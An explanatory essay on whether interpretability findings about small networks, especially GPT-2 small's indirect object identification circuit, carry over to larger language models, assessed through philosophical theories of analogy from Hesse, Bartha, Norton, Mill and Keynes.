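# Arguing by analogy from mechanisms in small neural networks to larger models

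## What is claimed when a finding in a small network is applied to a larger one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying its parts and working out how they interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects it with an older idea from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. Biologists explain how a neuron fires by describing how ion channels open and close, and interpretability researchers hope to explain how a network completes a sentence in the same way.

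The most detailed explanations of this kind concern small networks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this research, lists GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as having 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gerke reports in *Large 4*, a news article from October 2026, that the French company Mistral's model Large 4 has a trillion, about eight thousand times as many. People mostly want to understand models closer to the second size, so a researcher who has analyzed a small network is often tempted to make claims about large ones.

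Applying a finding from a small network to a larger one is an argument from analogy. Such an argument holds that because two things are alike in some known respects, they are probably alike in a further one. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out conditions for these arguments in the 1960s, but she was writing about models in physics, so applying her conditions to neural networks is a reconstruction. The source model is the network in which researchers found the mechanism, and the target model is the larger or different network about which they then make a claim.

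Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that mechanistic interpretability has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. Deciding this is difficult partly because a finding usually contains several claims, and some may hold in the second model while others fail.

### The parts of a transformer

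Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and its much larger successor, GPT-3, has 96.

Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its own result to them. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer receives the results of earlier layers through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

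A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads working in parallel and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. An attention head moves information by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at a later one. Where it reads from depends on a match between a "query" computed at the current position and "keys" computed at the earlier positions. Other weights in the head determine what it copies. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position without moving anything between positions. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP blocks than with attention heads and left them out of most of the models they analysed, which they called a major weakness of the work.

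### Ablation and activation patching

An attention pattern shows which tokens an attention head attends to, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers can ablate the head, removing its contribution by either setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average over many inputs. The average is usually better because later parts of the network may rely on the head's typical output as a kind of constant, which zeroing would also remove.

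Activation patching is more selective. A competent model completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the model on the first sentence and saves its internal values, runs it on the second for comparison, then runs it on the second again, overwriting one head's output with the value saved from the first. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, describes this design as two prompts and three runs. If the model's answer moves towards "Mary" in the last run, the head carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

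The direction of copying determines what is tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a value from the run that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so a test of necessity would miss both, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

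Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching detects only what differs between the prompts, and that its results hold only for the kind of prompt used. A component that detects that the text is English would not show up in the example above. An argument from a source model therefore starts from how the model does IOI on prompts of this kind, which is narrower than how it does IOI in general.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

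*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known result of these methods, the circuit behind IOI in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. This one contains 26 attention heads, which the paper sorts into seven classes. Together the heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

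In the example sentence, the computation begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. In a second route, a previous-token head copies information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and". Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, can then attend from the second "John" to that "and". Both routes provide the information that the name has appeared before, and where.

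S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) act at the last word, "to". They read the signal from the second "John" and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which turns those heads' attention away from "John". The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To test this copying, Wang and colleagues ran various names through the name-mover heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

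The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and a stronger one for its position. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 for the intact model. When they reversed only the position signal, the difference fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit.

On 100,000 prompts made from 15 sentence templates, the intact model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's probability averaged 49%. Wang and colleagues then kept the circuit and replaced every other head with its average value, computed on sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference between the two names fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness.

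Wang and colleagues acknowledged that faithfulness has limits as evidence. A smaller circuit without the backup heads described below came even closer to the full model's score. They therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Writing *F* for the average logit difference, *M* for the model, *C* for the circuit and *K* for the set of removed heads, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*. It was small for random choices of *K* and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original difference, which showed that something outside the circuit was helping.

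When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little for the task took over the copying. They named these heads backup name movers. Two further heads work against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

Later measurements of the behaviour do not agree with the first ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that it preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts and concluded that it does not solve the task at all. Xu used one sentence template where Wang and colleagues used 15, which may explain the difference, but Xu does not discuss it. It would be rash to set aside the result from 100,000 prompts because of these later measurements,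 but they suggest that even the behaviour to be explained varies with details of the set-up.

### Why researchers start small, and with what

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers, hoping to find simple patterns that they could later apply to larger models. Small models are also more practical to study. The damage test above must be run on every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. Small models also need so little computation that researchers can study many of them. Trott used a laptop to examine nine separately trained copies of each of four small models, at 16 points during their training. Wang and colleagues gave another reason when they compared their narrow and very detailed case to the model organisms of biology, whose study has been useful well beyond the one species.

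The networks that serve as sources are not all of one sort, though, and they support different arguments.

Some small networks are trained on a single artificial task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of that task, with six names, two markers and 60 possible sequences. A one-layer network with one head could not tell the two names in a sequence apart, but one with two heads reached perfect accuracy. The mechanism in such a network is easy to isolate because the network learns nothing else, which also makes it unlike any model trained on ordinary text.

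GPT-2 small is a small language model that learned to predict natural text, as larger models do, and indirect object identification (IOI) is one of many tasks it learned in the process. Its IOI circuit is messier, but GPT-2 small differs from the larger model in fewer ways. The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues fall in between, since they are language models without the standard MLP layers.

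Other sources are idealised models, built to show that an effect can occur. Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the best-known one, the toy model of superposition, in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. It compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then tries to recover the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each feature is rarely present, the network learns to store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, for instance five features in two dimensions. This model has no attention heads and does not process text. It supports a conditional claim about language models, that overlapping storage is useful if features are rare and outnumber the available dimensions. Anyone applying that claim to a particular language model still has to show that the model meets those conditions.

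### Four claims that can come apart

A researcher who says that GPT-2 small's IOI mechanism "is also in" a larger model could mean at least four things. They could mean that the larger model contains a component of the same type, such as a name-mover head, or that this component sits in a corresponding place. They could also mean that the larger model follows the same algorithm, an abstract procedure that different sets of components could implement. Or they could mean that the component accounts for an ability that extends beyond the task on which researchers found it. Trott draws similar but finer distinctions, which also cover when a component appears during training and how it connects to others.

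Claiming that a larger model has the same kind of head as a small one does not imply that the head is in the same place. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same job in two models. The layer may vary too. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in copies of four models from the Pythia family, which differed in size and in their random starting weights. These heads always appeared at nearly the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing.

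Finding a component in a larger model does not settle what it contributes there. On repeated random text, the induction heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit behave like textbook induction heads, raising the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. In the IOI task, they instead supply the position of a repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. Someone who knew only their usual function would have misjudged their role in this circuit.

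Xu found a sharper case in Pythia 1B, a model about eight times the size of GPT-2 small. It has heads with the attention pattern of name movers, one of which attends to the right name about 20 times as strongly as to the wrong one. Yet ablating the five strongest raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer the wrong name, so the heads do have some role. Whether Pythia 1B "has name-mover heads" therefore depends on whether the term refers to where a head attends or to what happens when it is ablated, both of which Wang and colleagues had checked in GPT-2 small.

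The algorithm can differ even when behaviour is identical. In Adhikari's two-head network one head writes roughly the sum of the two names into the residual stream and the other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, the wrong name cancels:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right.

GPT-2 small excludes the wrong name earlier, by steering the name movers' attention away from it before they copy anything. Adhikari's variant with two layers of one head each was trained on the same 60 sequences but learned another method, in which the second head depends on the first head's output. Larger models also differ from one another. Xu ablated previous-token heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, all of which prefer the right name on more than 99% of prompts. Accuracy fell by 82 points in Pythia 1B and rose by 6 and 26 points in the other two.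 Success on the same task is therefore weak evidence that models use the same mechanism. *CircuitKIT* nonetheless describes IOI as a mechanism whose circuit is "architecture-independent in principle", an assumption that would have to be tested by comparing models.

The broadest claim is that the mechanism explains a wider ability. Elhage and colleagues argued that induction heads can explain in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions, in their small models, but how far this extends to large ones is disputed. Someone might similarly infer from the IOI circuit, which completes the IOI sentences, that a model has a general mechanism for tracking who did what to whom. Such inferences call for caution even within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task,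 drawn from IOI and three other tasks, and found that circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs.

Wang and colleagues briefly tried the comparison on GPT-2 medium, the next model up. As in the smaller model, a few heads had most of the direct influence on the answer, but not all of them attended to the names.

### The universality hypothesis

The hope that findings will carry over is called universality, a term from research on image recognition. By 2020 a team at OpenAI had spent thousands of hours examining single neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew three claims from this work and called them speculative. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to.

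"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" supports its claim that different networks learn similar features with examples from several image models of different design, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. These models all contain curve detectors and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. It says that better evidence would involve characterising several features closely, showing that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

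Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability would survive if the universality hypothesis were false, but as a different kind of science. If the hypothesis held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this to studying anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated body plan, so that few people would study anything but humans and some domestic animals. They also described an intermediate possibility, in which some lessons transfer between models and others have to be learned afresh for each one.

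Later work has mostly pointed to that middle ground. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) were between 52% and 82% alike in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, and cautions that claims of universal patterns would need much broader evidence. Bereska and Gavves split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways on similar tasks and data. Weak universality holds only that networks converge on solutions with common underlying principles, while the features and circuits that implement them may vary. They think the evidence favours the weak form. A researcher who relies on it has some reason to expect the larger model to discard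 the repeated name somehow, but much less reason to expect it to do so with S-inhibition heads.

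## What does Hesse require of an argument from analogy?

To judge an analogy between GPT-2 small and a larger model, we have to list what they share and where they differ. Some of the terms philosophers use for such lists come from *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) by the economist John Maynard Keynes. He defined the positive analogy between two objects as everything that is true of both, and the negative analogy as everything that is true of one and false of the other. He also separated the known analogy, which depends on what people have found out so far, from the total analogy, which we would see only with complete knowledge.

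The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits Mary Hesse with distinguishing positive, negative and neutral analogies, and illustrates them with the billiard-ball model of a gas. The positive analogy consists of the properties that molecules and billiard balls share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties not yet known to belong to either group. If a physicist does not yet know whether molecules and balls behave alike in collisions, that property is part of the neutral analogy. An argument from analogy takes a property from the neutral group and concludes that the target, here the gas, has it too.

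Hesse arranged these properties in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two. Vertical relations connect the properties within each column, usually as cause and effect. One of her examples is whether the presence of people on the earth is a reason to expect people on the moon. In a passage that Pietsch quotes in *A causal approach to analogy*, she answers that this depends on how much the earth and the moon have in common, whether the shared properties help to explain why there are people on the earth, and whether anything peculiar to the moon would tend to prevent people from living there. The moon's lack of air would do so, however many other properties the two bodies share.

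### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse developed this idea into three conditions in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The philosopher Paul Bartha describes and criticises them in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

Her requirement of material analogy is that the horizontal relations include similarities between observable properties, of a kind that people can notice without a theory of either system. People knew that echoes resemble reflections long before they understood sound or light. Hesse contrasted this with formal analogy, in which two systems merely fit the same mathematics. Ohm's law for a wire and Poiseuille's law for a pipe are an example:

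Δ*v* = *iR* and Δ*p* = *V̇k*.

A voltage difference Δ*v* drives a current *i* through a wire against a resistance *R*, just as a pressure difference Δ*p* drives a flow *V̇* through a pipe, with a constant *k* playing the role of *R*. The equations relating these quantities differ only in their symbols.

Hesse's causal condition concerns the vertical relations. In the source, the inferred property must be causally connected, "in some acceptable scientific sense", to the shared ones. There must also be no compelling reason, before anyone examines the target, to deny that the same kind of connection could hold there.

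The last condition, that there be no essential difference, means that the known differences must not include the source's essential properties or causal relations. Hesse did not define "essential", but she suggested that it covers whatever has a close causal connection with the known similarities.

Hesse's example is heat. Scientists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries saw that heat flows from hotter to colder regions much as a fluid does, and the comparison greatly influenced the theory of heat conduction. It also led them to conclude that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, as Norton recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction*, Joule and others had shown that heat and work are convertible. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once people knew that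 heat is not conserved. Because her condition concerns known differences, an argument that was acceptable in 1800 could become unacceptable by 1850.

### The IOI circuit in Hesse's table

In this example, the source is GPT-2 small and the target is Qwen2.5-7B, a model whose weights Alibaba released in 2024. The table uses the base version, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. The inferred property is the IOI circuit.

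| | GPT-2 small (source) | Qwen2.5-7B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | | |
| Training objective | predict the next token | predict the next token |
| Solved task | completes IOI sentences | completes IOI sentences |
| **Negative analogy** | | |
| Size | 124 million parameters | 7.6 billion parameters |
| Depth | 12 layers | 28 layers |
| Attention type | every head has its own keys and values; position vectors added to the input | groups of heads share keys and values; position enters inside each head |
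| Training data | web pages, mostly English | about 18 trillion tokens in many languages, including code |
| Tokenizer | about 50,000 different tokens | about 152,000 different tokens |
| **Inferred property** | IOI circuit | IOI circuit? |

The row for the solved task is less certain than it looks, because later measurements of GPT-2 small's accuracy are well below the first. The entry for Qwen2.5-7B is an assumption, but a fairly safe one, since the much smaller models that Xu tested solved the task almost perfectly. Anyone making the argument could check it in a few minutes without looking inside the model.

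Nearly everything about the inside of Qwen2.5-7B belongs to the neutral analogy. The table doesn't show whether the model has heads that copy names to the output, whether other heads steer them away from the repeated name, or whether the MLP blocks do some of this work instead. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) includes a Qwen2.5 model in its analysis of IOI, so researchers can eventually fill in the last row. But the strength of the analogy depends on what they know before they examine the model.

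### What is observable in a network?

Hesse's requirement of observable similarity is awkward to apply to neural networks. A researcher with the weights can read every number in both the small and the large model, so in one sense everything about them is observable. But the models have different numbers of attention heads and vectors of different lengths, so the researcher can't find similarities by comparing the numbers entry by entry.

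Behaviour is the closest match to what Hesse had in mind, since anyone can see that both models write "Mary". Attention patterns come next, because a researcher could see, without knowing what either head contributes, that a head in each model attends from the last word to the right name. Calling both heads name movers goes further, because it implies that they copy the name and that the answer depends on their doing so. Xu's result for Pythia 1B shows that similarities in what heads attend to can mislead researchers about what the heads do.

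Norton finds the same difficulty in Hesse's examples. Hesse counted the likeness between the pitch of a sound and the colour of light as observable. But using that likeness requires numerical measures of pitch and colour, and Norton doubts that these are independent of the wave theories of sound and light.

### Two causal relations

The causal condition raises a different problem, because the circuit has causes as well as effects. Training and architecture produced it, and it in turn produces the right answers:

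training objective, data and architecture → IOI circuit → correct answers.

Wang and colleagues' ablations are good evidence for the arrow on the right. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) adds a sharper result. It scores sets of heads by how far they shift the answer. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three of the four S-inhibition heads together reached the 0.9 threshold. Pietsch, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, holds that causal knowledge is what allows people to tell effective interventions from ineffective ones. By that standard, these experiments establish a causal relation.

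Ablation shows what the parts of a finished network do, not what caused them to form, so it does not bear on the arrow on the left. To find out whether 12 layers or a certain kind of text led to S-inhibition heads, someone would have to train networks that differ only in that respect and see what forms in each. Adhikari did something like this on a tiny scale, and the differently built networks learned different methods. This suggests that architecture can determine which mechanism forms, at least in networks trained only on a symbolic version of the task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also examines five more networks with the GPT-2 small design, all trained the same way from different random starting points. These can show how reliably that design and training produce a certain circuit, but not which feature of the design or training is responsible, because all five networks share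 the same features.

The two similarities in the table therefore support the inference in different ways. The shared training objective is a possible cause of the circuit, which is the kind of connection Hesse wanted, but nobody has shown that the objective leads to this circuit in particular. The solved task is an effect of the circuit, so inferring the circuit from it is safe only if few other mechanisms could solve the task. Adhikari's networks and Xu's comparisons both suggest that several can.

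### Three objections to Hesse

Bartha and Norton both think Hesse was too strict about observable similarity. The analogy between gravity and electricity has been very fruitful, and Norton points out that it rests on the two fields obeying the same law, apart from a sign. Mathematicians argue by analogy without any observable similarity. This matters for transformers, because their equations are among the things they share most exactly. Shared equations are a fair reason to expect similar mechanisms, but a weak one on their own, because a transformer with random weights obeys the same equations as GPT-2 small and has no IOI circuit.

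The causal condition may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including a crooked path, swift motion and conduction by metals. He knew that points attract the laboratory fluid and inferred that they would also attract lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy notes that he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction by points, only that they had always occurred together. His argument was still a good one, and he ended it by calling for an experiment to test the conclusion.

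Pietsch accepts that a correlation can be enough for prediction, as long as a causal connection lies behind it, such as a common cause of both properties. A successful intervention needs a direct causal link. Suppose researchers found that nearly every model that solves IOI contains name-mover heads. They could predict such heads in the next model that solves IOI without knowing why the two go together. To change that model's answers by editing the heads, they would first have to establish that the answers depend on those heads.

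The condition about essential differences has a deeper flaw, according to Bartha. Hesse applied it to an analogy as a whole, but which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. For example, Joule's findings refute the inference, drawn from comparing heat to a fluid, that heat is indestructible, but they don't undermine the inference that heat passes along an iron bar at a rate proportional to the temperature difference, because none of the heat in the bar turns into work.

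Whether a difference between GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The difference in size is a serious obstacle to concluding that Qwen2.5-7B has exactly 26 heads in its circuit, but it hardly matters if the conclusion is only that the model somehow avoids repeating "John".

### Bartha's repair

Bartha's own theory, the articulation model, deals with this flaw by starting from the vertical relation. Bartha (2020) restates its two principles in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*. The first, prior association, requires the arguer to state clearly how the inferred property is connected with the others in the source. The connection may be a causal relation, a proof, an explanation or a statistical relation. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could extend to the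 target.

The features that play an essential part in the connection are its critical factors, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. In practice, the argument passes if the target is known to have a counterpart of at least one critical factor and is not known to lack a counterpart of any of them. A known lack of a counterpart is a critical difference, and no other difference counts against the argument.

Bartha illustrates the test with geometry. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y* and their sum is fixed at *c*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Its derivative, *c* − 2*x*, is zero when *x* = *c*/2, so the two sides are equal. The proof relies on a fixed sum, a formula for area and a theorem about maxima. Boxes whose edges have a fixed total length also have a fixed sum and a formula for volume, and a similar theorem holds for functions of two variables,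 so the cube plausibly has the largest volume. The extra dimension is not an essential difference between boxes and rectangles, because everything the proof needs has a counterpart for boxes.

The IOI argument fits a pattern that Bartha calls explanatory. Something explains a fact about the source, and its counterpart would explain a similar fact about the target, so it is plausible that the counterpart exists. Here, the circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, and a similar circuit would explain how Qwen2.5-7B does. This form of argument needs only a causal relation between the circuit and the answers, which ablation supports. That is an advantage over Hesse's version, which requires the researcher to know why training produced the circuit.

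The last task is to check the differences in the table against the steps of the circuit. The longest route through the circuit has four steps, each of which must come in a later layer than the one before, and 28 layers are more than enough for that. Greater size removes nothing that the circuit uses. The training data would be a critical factor in an argument about how the circuit arose, but they are not part of the explanation of how GPT-2 small picks the name.

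The tokenizer could matter, because a name mover copies one token. If Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer split a name into two tokens, a circuit like GPT-2 small's would output only the first. A researcher can avoid this by choosing names that are single tokens in both models.

Attention type needs the closest look. When groups of heads share keys and values, each head still has its own queries, and the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing the name movers' queries. The sharing therefore does not seem critical, but the handling of position might be. GPT-2 small adds a vector for each position to its input, so later heads can read positions from the residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B instead rotates the queries and keys inside each head by an angle that depends on position. This matters because the S-inhibition heads' stronger signal is about position. If that signal depends on the added vectors,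 Qwen2.5-7B lacks something the circuit needs. If it only records which of the two names came first, another model could compute it differently.

So far this difference is suspected rather than known, so the argument passes Bartha's test. The suspected difference also shows which row of the table to examine first. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studies IOI in two architecture families and also examines whether architectural choices can make large models tractable for existing methods.

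### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

Norton doubts that any list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that some part of the assessment still rests on intuitive judgment, however many rules a philosopher adds. Hesse left open what "causal" means, and Bartha's model would need a further theory of inference for each of its several types of vertical relation. Norton proposes instead that an argument from analogy is good when a particular fact about both systems licenses it.

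One of Norton's cases is Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and later merge with it. Mountain tops on the earth catch the morning sun in the same way. According to Norton, the argument is justified by the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, not by the overall likeness of the earth and the moon. A face turning towards a lantern would have illustrated that fact equally well.

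The Reynolds analogy in engineering is a more exact case. It lets engineers use the friction on a fluid flowing through a pipe to calculate how fast the fluid loses heat. It has the form *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures friction and the Stanton number *St* measures heat transfer. Engineers find out how far they can trust it by taking measurements, rather than by weighing similarities against differences. They have found that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and fails for fluids in smooth flow.

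The corresponding fact about language models would be that transformers of a certain description, trained to predict text, form S-inhibition heads and name movers. This is a local version of the universality hypothesis. If researchers knew this was true and that Qwen2.5-7B fitted the description, they could infer the circuit without any table. They don't know this, so the supposed fact is a conjecture, and all the risk in the inference comes from it.

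Bartha replies that in many good arguments the licensing fact is learned only at the end. Some nineteenth-century physicists proposed that the spectral lines of hydrogen are like the tones of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, since that was what they wanted to find out. The idea turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable to investigate. Bartha adds that Norton's theory doesn't help researchers find the licensing fact.

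A researcher who looks for S-inhibition heads in Qwen2.5-7B because GPT-2 small has them is in much the same position as those physicists. Bartha's reply seems right for a first comparison between two models. After several comparisons, Norton's advice is more useful, because researchers can then try to state which kinds of transformer have the circuit and test that statement directly, as engineers did with Reynolds's equation.

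### Plausible or probable

The tuning-fork hypothesis was plausible, but not necessarily ever likely. Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible". In the first, a claim is plausible if it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, and there are no degrees. In the second, plausibility is a degree of belief that can be expressed as a probability. John Stuart Mill had the second sense in mind when he wrote that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. Hesse's three conditions suit the first sense because they separate acceptable arguments from unacceptable ones without measuring their strength.

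Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can also make a claim more probable. According to *Models in Science*, Hesse argued in 1974 that a material analogy can. Bartha objects that the researcher already knows the similarities, so pointing them out adds no new evidence. At most, he thinks, they justify giving the claim a non-negligible probability before any testing.

He defends even this modest result by imagining a time when people knew only as much about GPT-2 small as they now know about Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who dismissed the idea of an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small then would have dismissed something that later research gave good reason to take seriously. We are in the same position with Qwen2.5-7B today, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea there. This is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't show how likely the possibility is.

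The same reasoning supports rival claims. A researcher who took Adhikari's two-head network as the source could argue that Qwen2.5-7B adds up the outputs of several heads so that the wrong name cancels out. That mechanism would also explain the right answers, and nothing in the table rules it out. Both claims are worth testing, but they can't both describe the main mechanism, so at most one can have a probability above one half.

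Probability also depends on how much the conclusion contains. Keynes proved that a more comprehensive conclusion cannot be more probable than a part of it. Let *A* be the claim that Qwen2.5-7B suppresses the repeated name before copying the other one, and *B* the claim that it does so with heads that act on the queries of name movers. Then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*),

which is never greater than P(*A*). Each further detail of GPT-2 small's circuit that a researcher includes can only leave the probability where it is or lower it.

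To raise the probability, Keynes would have advised looking at more sources, and at different ones. David Hume remarked that we trust the taste of an egg only after long experience of similar eggs. Keynes answered that Hume should have varied his experiments by trying eggs "in the town and in the country, in January and in June". For Keynes, a new instance helps only insofar as it may differ from the earlier ones, because the conclusion does not depend on any difference that leaves the result unchanged. Another copy of GPT-2 small with a new random seed adds only one difference, while a model with another tokenizer, a different treatment of position and ten times the parameters adds several. If that model had the same circuit, the inference to Qwen2.5-7B would be much stronger.

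## How many similarities are enough?

John Stuart Mill thought we could measure the strength of an analogy by weighing the number of known similarities between two things against the number of known differences. If they share nine of ten known properties, his rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the second has any further property of the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's only restriction was that we must already know a good deal about both things. He was willing to infer the characteristics of a newly discovered plant this way, but he rejected an argument for life on other planets because people knew so little about planets.

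The economist Roy Harrod gave the rule a statistical form in 1956. Each property of the source is like a ball in an urn, white if the target has the property too and black if it doesn't. The properties people know about are a random handful of these balls. If nine out of ten are white, most of the balls still in the urn are probably white. If the target had only half of the source's properties, the chance of drawing at least nine white balls out of ten would be 11/1,024, or about 1%.

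In the earlier table, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B are alike in two known respects (their training objective and their success on IOI sentences) and differ in five. Mill's rule therefore gives a probability of 2/7, or about 0.29, that Qwen2.5-7B has the IOI circuit.

### Counting and bias

That figure is easy to change without learning anything. Both models split text into tokens, turn the tokens into vectors, pass the vectors through a stack of layers, add each layer's result to a residual stream, ignore later tokens, compute queries, compute keys, have several attention heads in each layer, have an MLP block in each layer, and end with one logit per token in the vocabulary. Adding these ten similarities to the list raises the probability to 12/17, or 0.71. A critic could lower it again by counting each language that appears only in Qwen2.5-7B's training data as a separate difference.

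Philosophers call this the counting problem. Mill's rule needs a proportion, but there is no fixed set of properties from which to calculate it. Pietsch also points out that two people who agreed on a list of properties would still have no general way to weigh a shared colour against a difference in size.

Harrod's version also has a bias problem. Drawing balls from an urn gives a fair sample because nobody's intentions affect the draw and one draw doesn't affect the next. Neither condition holds when comparing models. A model that computes queries also computes keys, so those two similarities should count as one. People tend to list similarities if they favour an analogy and differences if they don't. Even a neutral researcher who hasn't yet looked inside Qwen2.5-7B knows mostly what its developer published, such as its dimensions and vocabulary size, and these are a poor sample for drawing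 conclusions about circuits.

Counting similarities has some use when nobody knows which features matter. Suppose the two models differ in one of the ten features a researcher lists, and the larger model has the mechanism if it matches the smaller one on every feature that matters. If only one feature matters, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance that the models match on it is 0.9, which agrees with Mill's rule. If *r* features matter, the chance that the models match on all of them is 1 − *r*/10, which is 0.7 for three features and 0.5 for five, but counting similarities does not show what *r* is.

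### Irrelevant similarities and decisive differences

Usually researchers do know something about which features matter, and then counting similarities can badly mislead them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an extreme example in 1964. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Congruence has all three properties too. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The shared properties have nothing to do with gathering in groups, so they don't support the argument.

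In networks, one difference can outweigh any number of similarities. A one-layer copy of GPT-2 small could have the same tokenizer, position vectors, number of heads per layer, training text and objective as the 12-layer original, and differ only in depth and the resulting smaller number of parameters. Yet one layer is too few for the IOI circuit's longest route, which takes four successive steps.

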